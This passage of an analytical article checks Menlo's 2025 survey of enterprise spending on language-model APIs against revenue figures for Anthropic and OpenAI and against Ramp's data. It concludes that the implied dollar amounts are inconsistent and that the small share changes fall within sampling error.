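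Tully and colleagues also estimate the whole market for model APIs at $12.5 billion. Multiplying that by the shares gives dollar amounts to compare with other evidence:

| Company | Menlo's share | Implied API revenue | Other evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | $5.0 billion | Just under $4.6 billion from all products |
| OpenAI | 27% | $3.4 billion | About $2 billion forecast for the API |
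| Google | 21% | $2.6 billion | – |

Anthropic's row can't be right. The company's revenue for the year, which Mills quotes from a Reuters report on its stock market prospectus, includes subscriptions as well as the API and counts cloud sales in full. Either the market was smaller than $12.5 billion or Anthropic's share was below 40%.

OpenAI's $3.4 billion is very close to the $3.5 billion that its customers may have spent directly and through Azure, though the match is probably a coincidence. Menlo's market total excludes model serving by cloud companies such as Azure, but a company that ran OpenAI's models on Azure would presumably still have reported them among its workloads. The shares and the total may not cover the same purchases, so multiplying one by the other is unreliable.

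The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic is a little more useful than the dollar amounts. Menlo puts OpenAI at about two-thirds of Anthropic's level. If OpenAI's API earned $2 billion, Anthropic's would have earned about $3 billion, which is believable given Anthropic's total revenue of $4.6 billion. But if the survey counted Azure workloads, OpenAI's side of the ratio should include Azure sales. Anthropic can't have sold more than $4.6 billion through its API, so Menlo's ratio holds only if OpenAI's combined API and Azure sales were below about $3.1 billion. If they were closer to $3.5 billion, Menlo's ratio is too low.

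The survey and Ramp's data can both be true because they measure different things. Menlo estimates how companies divide their API spending, while Ramp's count includes firms that pay only for ChatGPT. In Ramp's data, more than twice as many businesses paid OpenAI as Anthropic in December 2025. Coding probably explains much of the difference, since Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%.

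Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's share at 25% in July, two points lower than in the later report. OpenAI may have stopped losing ground to Anthropic in the second half of 2025, but a two-point change is too small to show that. Even in a simple random poll of 495 people, a result of 27% would have a margin of error of about four points, and weighting by company size makes the true margin wider.
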